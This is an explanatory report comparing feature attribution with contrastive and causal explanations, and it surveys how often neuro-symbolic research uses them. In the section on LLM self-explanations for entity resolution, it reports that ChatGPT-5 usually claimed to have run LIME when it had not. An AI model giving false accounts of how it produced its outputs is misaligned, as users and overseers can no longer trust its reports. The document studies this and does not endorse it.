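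## How do these explanations differ from feature attribution, and where do they sit among interpretability methods?

To test a causal model of a network, researchers need access to the network's internal states and a hypothesis about what those states represent. Feature attribution requires no such hypothesis, and some versions need only the network's outputs. Surveys group these methods differently. Kaddour and colleagues discuss feature attribution and contrastive explanation as two classes of causal explanation, and count counterfactual explanations as contrastive. Saeed and Omlin (2021), in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, list causal explanations as one research direction and contrastive and counterfactual explanations as another.

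An explanation can be both contrastive and causal, and treating the two as rival categories causes some of the confusion. An explanation is contrastive if the question it answers includes a foil. Whether it is causal depends on whether anyone changed something to get the evidence, and on what they changed.

A method can be contrastive, causal, both or neither. Layer-wise relevance propagation on a single logit is neither, since it divides one score among the inputs without changing anything. Applying it to the difference between two logits adds a foil, which makes it contrastive but still not causal. Erasing a word and measuring the fall in one logit is causal but not contrastive. Rewriting a review until a classifier outputs a chosen foil is both. The gradient is a borderline case of a causal method, because it gives the effect of a tiny change to the input without making that change.

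*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that observing a network can establish only associations between its components and its behaviour. Interventions such as activation patching support claims about how an edit affects behaviour over a given set of prompts, measured, for example, by the average change in a token's probability. They don't automatically support claims about other prompts.

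### The methods side by side

Three of the methods in the table below are not mainly contrastive or causal. Probing, as in the tests on BERT, only reads information from a network's internal states. Sparse dictionary methods split internal states into a long list of directions, only a few of which are active at a time, and researchers then try to label each direction by the inputs that activate it. Rule extraction searches for readable rules that reproduce a network's behaviour. One approach is model induction, Schwalbe and Finzel's term for inferring an approximate, explainable substitute from the network's inputs and outputs. LIME also builds an approximate substitute, but only for the network's behaviour around a single input.

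| Method | Question answered | What changes | Local or global | Post hoc or by design | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain attribution | How much does each input feature contribute to this output? | Nothing, or input features | Local; averages are global | Post hoc | Outputs or gradients |
| Contrastive attribution | How much does each feature favour the fact over the foil? | Nothing, or input features | Local; averages are global | Post hoc | Scores of both outputs, sometimes gradients |
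| Counterfactual edits | Which similar input would have produced another output? | Input features or words | Local | Post hoc | Outputs; gradients help the search |
| Logical explanations | Which features guarantee the output, and which could alter it? | Input features, across all permitted values | Local | Post hoc | The complete model |
| Concept effects | How would the output differ if a concept were different? | A concept, in the text or in internal vectors | Local or global | Post hoc | Outputs, or internal states |
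| Activation patching | Does this internal state affect the output? | An internal state | Local; averages are global | Post hoc | Reading and writing internal states |
| Causal abstraction | Does the network respond to interventions as a simple causal model does? | Internal states matched to variables | Global, for the inputs tested | Post hoc, or by design if training enforces the match | Reading and writing internal states |
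| Probing | What information can a model read from this state? | Nothing | Global | Post hoc | Reading internal states |
| Sparse dictionary features | Which recurring directions make up the internal activity? | Nothing, until someone alters a feature | Both | Post hoc | Reading internal states; writing to test a feature |
| Rule extraction | Which readable rules behave like the network? | Nothing inside the network | Usually global | Post hoc | Outputs, sometimes internal states |

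Several rows overlap. Erasure counts as attribution because it produces a score for each feature, but it is also an intervention on the input. Integrated gradients and Shapley values also use a contrast, but with a baseline input rather than another output. For example, asking why an applicant scored higher than the average applicant is different from asking why the model chose approval rather than refusal. Probing and sparse dictionaries become part of a causal explanation when researchers change a direction found with these methods and rerun the network, as Anthropic's researchers did with the Texas features.

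### Two rules with the same scores

A score for each feature leaves out how the features work together. The lender in the earlier example approves a loan if the applicant has a steady income ($a$) and either savings ($b$) or a guarantor ($c$). The applicant has all three, and the baseline applicant has none. We find the Shapley values by adding the three features in each of the six possible orders and noting which one turns the refusal into an approval. Income does so in four orders, savings in one and the guarantor in one, so the scores are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

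From these scores, nobody could tell that losing the income alone would lead to a refusal, while savings and guarantor would have to go together. A second lender shows that the information really is missing:

$$f = a \text{ AND } (b \text{ OR } c), \qquad g = a \text{ OR } (b \text{ AND } c)$$

The second lender, $g$, approves anyone who has an income or has both savings and a guarantor. Adding income again changes the decision to approval in four of the six orders, so the Shapley values are still 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. But if this applicant lost her income, the second lender would still approve the loan.

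The two lenders' rules differ in necessity and sufficiency. A feature's value is necessary for an output if changing that feature alone would change the output. It is sufficient if the output stays the same however the other features change. For this applicant, income is necessary but not sufficient under the first lender's rule, and sufficient but not necessary under the second's. The same definitions apply to sets of features. The first rule's abductive sets, such as income plus savings, are minimal sufficient sets. The abductive and contrastive sets are swapped under the second rule, so the logical explanations differ between the lenders even though the Shapley values do not.

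*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal and Tan, 2020) treats necessity and sufficiency as matters of degree. A feature's necessity is the share of changes to it that alter the output while the other features stay fixed. Its sufficiency is the share of cases in which the output stays the same when the feature keeps its value and the others vary. If all combinations of the other features are equally likely, the sufficiency of income is 3/4 for the first lender and 1 for the second. Mothilal and Tan argue that counterfactual explanations are about necessity, while LIME and Shapley values are closer to sufficiency. Shapley values do not measure sufficiency exactly, however, since income has the same Shapley value under both lenders' rules.

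*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) uses counterfactuals as the baseline instead of the usual background data, so that the attribution scores concern changes that would reverse the decision. In tests on three public datasets, this gave better guidance on which features to change than existing attribution methods did, although users also needed to know the direction of each change.

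However, it doesn't distinguish the two lenders. The first would refuse the applicant if she lost her income, or if she lost both savings and guarantor. Income gets all the credit under the first counterfactual, and savings and guarantor get half each under the second, so the averages are 1/2 for income and 1/4 each for savings and guarantor. The second lender would refuse her if she lost her income together with either of the other two, which gives the same averages.

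A simpler way to get these numbers is to give each counterfactual one point and split it equally among the features it changes. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions on the counterfactuals, Shapley values are equivalent to scores based on how often features change. Feature attributions and counterfactual explanations can therefore agree exactly once the counterfactuals are reduced to scores, but only the list of counterfactuals shows which features have to change together.

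### When scores do no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a far more general result about methods that are complete and linear. A complete method's scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. If a model is a sum of functions that each take a single feature, a linear method's score for each feature depends only on that feature's function. Integrated gradients and Shapley values are both complete and linear.

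An example with one feature shows the problem. Suppose an applicant has an income of 5, the baseline is 0, and the lender uses one of these models:

$$f_1(x) = \frac{x}{5}, \qquad f_2(x) = \min\left(\frac{x}{2},\; 6 - x\right)$$

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 for the applicant, so every complete method gives her income a score of 1. Yet a small pay rise would increase the first model's output and reduce the second's. A positive score therefore does not mean that increasing the feature would raise the output.

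The theorem treats this as a test between two hypotheses about how the model behaves near the input, such as "rising" and "falling". The user sees only the attribution and has to choose. Specificity is the probability of correctly keeping the first hypothesis, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly choosing the second, each taken for the model on which the user does worst. For any complete and linear method and any way of using its scores,

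$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the input and that the baseline includes values outside the region the user is asking about. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this second assumption, but linear models do not, and for them the scores do reveal how the model behaves. The theorem still applies when the user names a foil, because $f$ can be the difference between two logits.

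This is a worst-case result, and real training might rarely produce the models it depends on. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. For 20 test examples per dataset, they used attributions to judge whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output is sensitive to the feature at all. They found the true answers by varying each feature by up to 10% of its range.

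Shapley values and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) did much better on some tabular datasets, though not reliably. On images, every method performed close to random guessing, but the image tests covered single pixels, so they are weaker evidence about whole regions.

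The plain gradient does well for a simple reason: it describes the model at the input itself and ignores the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it can always tell whether the output is sensitive to a feature, provided the change in question is small enough. For larger changes, they recommend running the model on the changed inputs. Suppose the output's slope never exceeds $L$, the feature can vary over a range $\delta$, and the user wants to detect an effect of size $\varepsilon$. Trying $n$ random values never gives a false alarm, and it finds such an effect with a probability of at least

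$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

If the fraction is 0.1, then 22 runs are enough for a probability of 90%. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features that may change together. In one example, ten pixels of a possible watermark take about 20,000 runs.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns rankings of correlated features. If income and savings nearly always rise together, a lender may train one model that relies mostly on income and later another, equally accurate, that relies mostly on savings. The ranking then has to change when the lender retrains, or it will be wrong about one of the models, unless it leaves the two features unranked. This matters to a lender that retrains every month and wants to give consistent reasons, but it is not an objection to an attribution that describes a single model.

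### How often attributions and counterfactuals agree

Mothilal and Tan measured necessity and sufficiency on three datasets about income and credit, using 200 test cases from each. To test whether a feature was necessary, they let a program search for counterfactuals by changing only that feature. To test whether it was sufficient, they fixed the feature and let the program change all the others. They asked for between one and eight different counterfactuals per case.

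On the German-Credit dataset, which has 20 features, none of the three features that LIME or Shapley values ranked highest had a necessity above 50%, and many were below 30%. Changing the other features together produced almost all the counterfactuals requested. Sufficiency was close to zero on two of the datasets. On the third, LendingClub, the dominant feature was the grade that the company gives each loan. Changing the feature that LIME ranked first was nearly always enough to produce one counterfactual there, but sufficiency with varied counterfactuals was still below 20%.

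These figures make attribution look worse than it is. The German-Credit comparison is between one feature and 17 that can all change at once. A yes-or-no feature has only one other value, so changing it alone can't produce eight different counterfactuals. Few models have a single sufficient feature for any method to find, and the first lender's rule has none. Higher-ranked features also tended to be more necessary, so the rankings contained useful information.

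Mothilal and Tan also scored features by how often they changed in the counterfactuals. DiCE is a method that looks for varied counterfactuals, and on German-Credit its scores had a correlation below 0.25 with those of LIME and Shapley values. In 98% of cases, DiCE's top two features were the ones LIME ranked 13th and 18th on average. Some of this disagreement comes from requiring variety, which forces the search to use less important features. A simpler counterfactual method agreed more closely with LIME and Shapley values than it did with DiCE.

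The disagreement matters more in the hospital example, a network with 222 inputs that predicts whether an emergency patient will be admitted. LIME's scores emphasised the patients' complaints, which would make the model look fair. DiCE and Shapley values gave more weight to demographic features such as race and gender. LIME's scores had almost no correlation with the Shapley values, so an auditor who used only LIME could have reached the opposite conclusion from one who used only Shapley values.

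### When a language model supplies both explanations

Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, compared the two kinds of explanation when language models explain their own decisions. Entity resolution means deciding whether two records, such as two shops' listings for a camera, describe the same thing. Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and Llama-3.1-8B made this decision on ten datasets. For each answer, they scored the records' features and gave a changed pair of records that should reverse it. The researchers used three kinds of prompt to get these explanations, either for whole fields such as "model" or for single words.

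Teofili and colleagues tested the scores by removing the highest-scoring features step by step and measuring how well the model still performed. They summarized the results as the area under a curve, where a smaller area means the removed features mattered more. They tested the counterfactuals by giving them back to the model. The comparison methods, including CERTA, produce their explanations by running the model on many altered records.

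| Explanations of whole fields | Area after removing top features (lower is better) | Counterfactuals that reversed the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the language model | 0.15–0.32 | 63–81% |
| Computed from altered records | below 0.10 | 82–100% |

The models' attributions and counterfactuals often didn't match. Teofili and colleagues calculated the share of the total attribution score that belonged to the features the counterfactual changed. For whole fields, this share averaged between 0.06 and 0.78 depending on the model and prompt, and for single words between 0.03 and 0.25. The paper's text and figure contradict each other on which model was the most consistent. The measure has no fixed standard for a good result, because a counterfactual that changes every field automatically scores 1, while one that changes a single word out of 200 would score about 0.005 if the attribution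 were spread evenly.

CERTA's feature scores and counterfactuals agreed better, partly because both come from the same trials. CERTA scores a field by how often changing that field is needed to reverse the model's answer.

Teofili and colleagues also asked the models how they had produced their scores. None of the models had run LIME or a similar algorithm. ChatGPT-5's answers usually stated that it had run LIME and gave the formulas, though several described the numbers as "illustrative placeholders".

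### What attribution is good for

The main argument for attribution is that it requires less computation. One backward pass through a network gives the gradient for every input feature, regardless of how many there are, whereas a counterfactual search may need hundreds of runs to explain one decision. Attribution also needs no editor, list of concepts or hypothesis about the network's internal states. Even slower attribution methods can do most of their computation in advance. Kaddour and colleagues describe CXPlain, which measures how much each feature reduces the model's error on a set of training examples, then trains a second model to predict these scores for new inputs. With 1,000 examples and 20 features, the measurements take 21,000 runs, but explaining a new input then requires running only the second model.

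Attribution scores that take little compute can also show where to use a test that takes more. For example, MiCE's edits were smaller when it used gradients to select which words to mask than when it masked words at random. The gradients did not have to explain the prediction correctly, because MiCE used the classifier to check every edit.

Teofili and colleagues found that a language model's own feature scores can serve this purpose even though they are unreliable. Their hybrid method, Ellmer, collects the features that the model scored highest under the three prompts, and CERTA or a similar method then alters only those. With CERTA, average faithfulness differed by only 0.01 from the full search, and the counterfactuals were just as valid. The paper's abstract reports a saving of up to a factor of ten, while its results section reports a factor of ten to a hundred.

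A screen like this can still miss features that matter only in combination. A screen based on erasure would drop the first lender's savings and guarantor, and so miss that losing both leads to a refusal. One based on Shapley values would keep them, because Shapley values also include the effects of features in combination. Computing Shapley values exactly requires running the model once for every subset of the features, which means eight runs for this lender but more than a million for a model with 20 features.

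## How often does neuro-symbolic research use them?

The first lender's rule, $f = a \text{ AND } (b \text{ OR } c)$, shows which features have to change together, which the attribution scores did not show. A neural network that makes the same decisions has no such rule to read. Neuro-symbolic systems combine neural networks with explicit rules, graphs or programs, so contrastive and causal explanations should be easier to produce for them. Reviews of the field sort papers by other criteria, so it is hard to find out how often researchers produce these explanations.

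### What symbols make easier

Both kinds of explanation need named conditions or variables. To explain why one output occurred rather than another, someone has to state a difference, which in a rule-based system can be a condition that the case fails to meet. To explain what would happen after a change, someone has to set a variable to a new value, which is simple if the system has a variable called "service". Concept bottleneck models, for example, make a network predict a few readable concepts first and compute the output from those. If the restaurant network worked this way, a user could change the service from bad to good, leave the food as it is, and read the new rating. As Michel--Delétie and Sarker note in *Neuro-Symbolic methods for Trustworthy AI*, people already use decision trees and logical rules as explanations, and both consist of symbols.

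The advantage disappears if a symbol doesn't mean what its name suggests. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026) lists "concept leakage" among the limitations of concept bottlenecks. The restaurant network might, for instance, use the exact value of "service" to pass on the reviewer's general mood, so changing that value would change the information about mood as well as the service.

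### Two years of conference papers

Michel--Delétie and Sarker reviewed papers from 2021 and 2022 at leading AI conferences, which published more than 10,000 papers in those two years. In one search, they looked for titles containing "symbol", "logic", "reason", "induction", "abduction", "concept", "hybrid", "ontology", "relational", "compositional" or "rule", then checked whether the papers often used words such as "interpretable", "explanation", "trust", "fair" or "safe". In the other, they started from titles that suggested a concern with trustworthiness and looked for repeated use of "symbol" and its derivatives.

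Michel--Délétie and Sarker included a paper only if it used symbolic knowledge actively, in a way that contributed to trustworthiness. They left out systems that presented their explanations as graphs but never used the graphs themselves. Trustworthiness also had to be a central aim of the paper, which they admit made the selection partly subjective.

They report 54 papers, of which 52 are about interpretability, one is about fairness and one about safety. Sixteen papers present ways to learn rules or decision trees. Michel--Delétie and Sarker sort the others by the symbols they use: logic (13), graphs (10) and other structures (13), such as symbolic descriptions of objects. They also classify 34 papers by the kind of interpretability they offer:

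| Dimension | Counts |
|---|---|
| Scope | 18 local, 13 global, 3 ambiguous |
| Stage | 24 by design, 8 post hoc, 2 ambiguous |
| Model range | 25 for a specific model, 7 for any model, 2 ambiguous |

Michel--Delétie and Sarker conclude from the first row that local explanations slightly outnumber global ones. Their count excludes the 16 rule-learning papers, which they describe as usually global. If those were included, global explanations would probably outnumber local ones.

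The journal *Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence* listed the review as under peer review in April 2026, and its records don't show that it has passed. Michel--Delétie and Sarker wrote in their cover letter that this was their third submission and that reviewing delays had left the paper out of date.

### One contrastive paper and one causal paper

Michel--Délétie and Sarker do not count papers by type of explanation. They say only that the "other" group ranges from contrastive explanations to causal models. However, they describe most of the papers in a sentence each, which allows a rough count.

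Two papers clearly fit. Sreedharan and colleagues (2022) give contrastive explanations of an agent's decisions, and Geiger and colleagues (2022) align a network with a causal model through interchange intervention training. Each is one of 54 papers, or about 2%. Michel--Delétie and Sarker classify the first as local, post hoc and suitable for any model. They classify the second as global but ambiguous on the other two dimensions, because it changes how a network is trained without fundamentally changing its structure.

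A third candidate is *Causal and Interpretable Rules for Time Series Analysis* (Dhaou, Bertoncello and colleagues, 2021), which is in the rule-learning group. Judging by its title, its rules may describe which events in the data cause others. It would count as a causal explanation of a model only if the rules described how changes affect the model's decisions.

### When the foil is another plan

Sreedharan and colleagues study systems that choose a series of actions, so the foil is another plan rather than another label. A user who expected the system to act differently proposes a plan. Using concepts the user has specified, the system replies that a step in this plan is impossible because a precondition is missing, or that the plan has a higher cost. It derives these answers from a partial symbolic model of a local approximation of the task, so nobody has to write rules for the whole task.

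Suppose a robot drives around a building to reach a storeroom, and a user asks why it did not use the side door. The user has specified three concepts: the robot is carrying the key, the lights are on, and the battery is full. One way to look for a missing precondition is to compare past situations in which the robot opened the door with the situation the user's plan would lead to.

| Situation | Carrying the key | Lights on | Battery full | Door opens |
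|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past case 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Past case 2 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Past case 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| User's plan | no | yes | yes | no |

The door once opened with the lights off and once with the battery low, so neither concept can be a precondition. The robot was carrying the key every time the door opened, but it would not have the key under the user's plan. The explanation is then "the robot could not have opened the side door, because it was not carrying the key". If the robot did have the key under that plan, the explanation might instead be about energy use, for example that the side door requires 9 units and the route around the building only 6.

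Three past cases don't prove that the key matters. Perhaps the robot carried it only when a caretaker was there to open the door, and "caretaker present" is not one of the user's concepts. An experimenter could test this by sending the robot to the door with the key and no caretaker. The user's vocabulary makes the answer readable but limits which causes it can include.

An answer about preconditions and costs justifies the robot's choice but may not reveal how a network made it. The network might have avoided the side door because it had learned to prefer wide corridors, and the user would still hear about the key. That explanation would be unfaithful to the network even though it correctly described the task.

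Sreedharan and colleagues also ran a user study. Michel--Delétie and Sarker name only five papers in their sample that did so, and note that such studies are not standardised.

### How far to trust the 2%

The search could have missed relevant papers because its title keywords did not include "contrastive", "counterfactual" or "causal". The title of Geiger and colleagues' paper, *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, contains none of the keywords ("inducing" does not match "induction"), so the paper must have been found through the search for titles about trustworthiness. The search would have missed a similar paper whose title mentioned only causal structure. The list of conferences also leaves out those devoted to language processing, although much of the research on contrastive attribution and concept effects is about language models.

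Michel--Delétie and Sarker do not describe the 16 rule-learning papers individually, which leaves a larger gap. If four of these papers offered contrastive explanations, the share would rise from about 2% to 9%. This is plausible because rules suit contrastive explanation. Their one-sentence descriptions of other papers may also omit contrastive explanations that were not the main contribution.

The totals are also inconsistent. The text gives 54 papers, but the counts by year add up to 55 (18 and 37) and the counts by venue to 53. The lists by type of symbol contain 52 papers, including the one on fairness. Adding the safety paper gives 53, which matches the venue total. By that count, 51 papers are about interpretability, not 52. The discrepancy hardly affects the 2% figure, because one paper is 1.8% of 55 and 1.9% of 53.

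The counts by scope and stage have more serious errors. One paper is listed as both local and global, two rule-learning papers are included although that group was supposed to be excluded, and the list of papers that are explainable by design has 25 entries instead of 24. A difference of one or two papers in these counts therefore means little.

The result also depends on what counts as causal. Finkelstein and colleagues (2022) explain an agent's behaviour by applying transformations to the model of its environment, which is arguably an intervention. An, Lai and Han (2022) use "dynamic ablation" in a rule-guided attribution method, which is also causal if the ablation works like erasure. Including both papers would raise the causal share from 2% to 6%.

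The estimate is also uncertain because the sample is small. With one contrastive paper among 54, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from 0.05% to 10%, even if the papers were a random sample of neuro-symbolic research. They are not a random sample, and they end in 2022, before most of the work on causal abstraction.

The low share also doesn't mean that neuro-symbolic researchers prefer feature attribution, which makes up only about 2% of the sample too. Only the method by An and colleagues has a title or description that clearly identifies it as attribution. A paper on fake news comes close, since it finds the parts of a news-sharing network that matter most to a model's decision. The inclusion rule is enough to make attribution rare, because it excludes ordinary methods such as LIME, which assign scores without using any symbolic knowledge.

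### Larger and newer reviews

Three other reviews cover more papers, but their main categories do not separate contrastive, counterfactual and causal explanations from other kinds.

| Review | Papers | Period | Main basis for sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michel--Delétie and Sarker | 54 | 2021–2022 | Type of symbol; scope, stage and model range |
| Stan and colleagues | 273 | 2017 to June 2025 | When and how symbols are used |
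| Zhang and Sheng | 191 | Since 2013 | How readable the representations and decisions are |
| Mättas and colleagues | 152 | Mainly 2020 to mid-2026 | Goal, type of connection and function |

Stan and colleagues (July 2026) divide their studies into three groups. In 79 studies, researchers extract symbols from a trained network. In 71, they use symbols to guide a network's training, for instance by penalising outputs that break a rule. The other 123 involve hybrid systems, which reach their outputs partly through symbolic reasoning. Rules and decision trees are the most common form of explanation. Among the extraction studies, for example, 22 extract rules and 13 extract trees.

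Stan and colleagues write that explanations need to be contrastive and tied to concepts people understand, but contrast is not one of their categories, so anyone who counted papers by category would overlook relevant work such as Van Looveren and Klaise's (2021) method for counterfactual explanations. Stan and colleagues first put that study among those that use symbols during training, then moved it to rule extraction, calling the original placement a coding error.

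The larger sample is not random either. Stan and colleagues started with 3,749 reports and used a program to group them by topic and select about 14% for closer reading. The program gave a weight of 0.55 to how much a paper differed from others on its topic and 0.45 to how typical it was. This is a sensible way to cover a broad field, but it favours unusual papers, so a method's share of the sample may differ from its share of the field. The lists of studies for each category include neither the paper by Sreedharan and colleagues nor the one by Geiger and colleagues.

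The two reviews also disagree about papers they share. Michel--Delétie and Sarker classify a method by Chen and Forbus (2021) for detecting relations between objects in images as explainable by design, while Stan and colleagues include it among the methods that extract explanations from a finished network. The overall figures for 2021 and 2022 also differ, with extraction accounting for 29 of 75 studies (39%) in the newer review and post hoc methods for 8 of 34 (24%) in the older one. Different selection rules could explain much of this gap. But if reviewers cannot agree on whether an explanation is post hoc, a count of contrastive or causal explanations would also need precise definitions and more than one coder.

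In *Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Zhang and Sheng (2024) sort 191 studies into five classes by how well people can read what passes between the neural and symbolic parts and how well they can follow the decision. The lowest class, where both are largely hidden, contains 74 studies, and the next, where both are partly readable, contains 110. The three most readable classes contain only seven studies in total.

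One system in the lowest class predicts missing links in a knowledge graph, a network of facts about people, places or things. The facts are symbols, but the system turns them into vectors and uses a neural network to predict the link. A user can read the input and output but can't see why the system chose one link over another. Using symbols is therefore not enough to make contrastive or causal explanations easy. Zhang and Sheng include many systems that were not designed mainly to be interpretable, so their low ratings don't contradict Michel--Delétie and Sarker, who selected papers that aimed for interpretability.

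The most recent review, Mättas, Järv and Tammet's *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, classifies 152 papers by their goals for combining neural and symbolic parts (performance, understandability, reliability and ethics), how the parts are connected, and what functions they serve in the system. Mättas and colleagues don't list explanation as a function because they treat it as an outcome of other functions, such as reasoning or oversight.

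They mention contrastive explanations in a sentence about systems that separate perception from logic, and cite three papers. The same sentence also credits these systems with showing their reasoning step by step, and doesn't specify which paper supports which claim. The three papers are examples, not the result of a search for every contrastive explanation in the sample. Three out of 152 is again about 2%, but this is a coincidence and doesn't confirm the earlier figure.

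Mättas and colleagues also recommend testing faithfulness causally, by changing an input, an intermediate concept or a stored fact and checking whether the explanation and the answer change together as the symbolic rules predict. In the restaurant example, changing "service" from bad to good should alter both the rating and the reason given for it. If the rating changes but the explanation still cites bad service, the explanation fails the test. Such tests may be rare. Michel--Delétie and Sarker found that papers do not often assess whether explanations match the decision process, and Stan and colleagues call measuring causal faithfulness at scale an open problem.

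### What a better count would need

Surveys of explainable AI in general are not a fair comparison for the 2%, even when they count types of explanation. Stan and colleagues note that other surveys cover LIME, Shapley-based scores, saliency maps and counterfactual explanations extensively. None of these methods has to use symbols. A survey that includes them will find more attribution than one that requires symbols to play an active part, regardless of what neuro-symbolic researchers prefer.

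A fair comparison would apply the same questions to both groups of papers: whether the explanation names a foil, whether anyone changed something to obtain it, and whether the change was to an input, a concept or an internal state. Coders would have to allow several answers per paper, so that Van Looveren and Klaise's method would count as counterfactual even if a reviewer also filed it under rules. Coders would also have to record what a system could explain separately from what researchers tested. A decision tree can supply a contrastive explanation for any of its outputs, but a paper that reports only the tree's accuracy provides no evidence that anyone used it that way.
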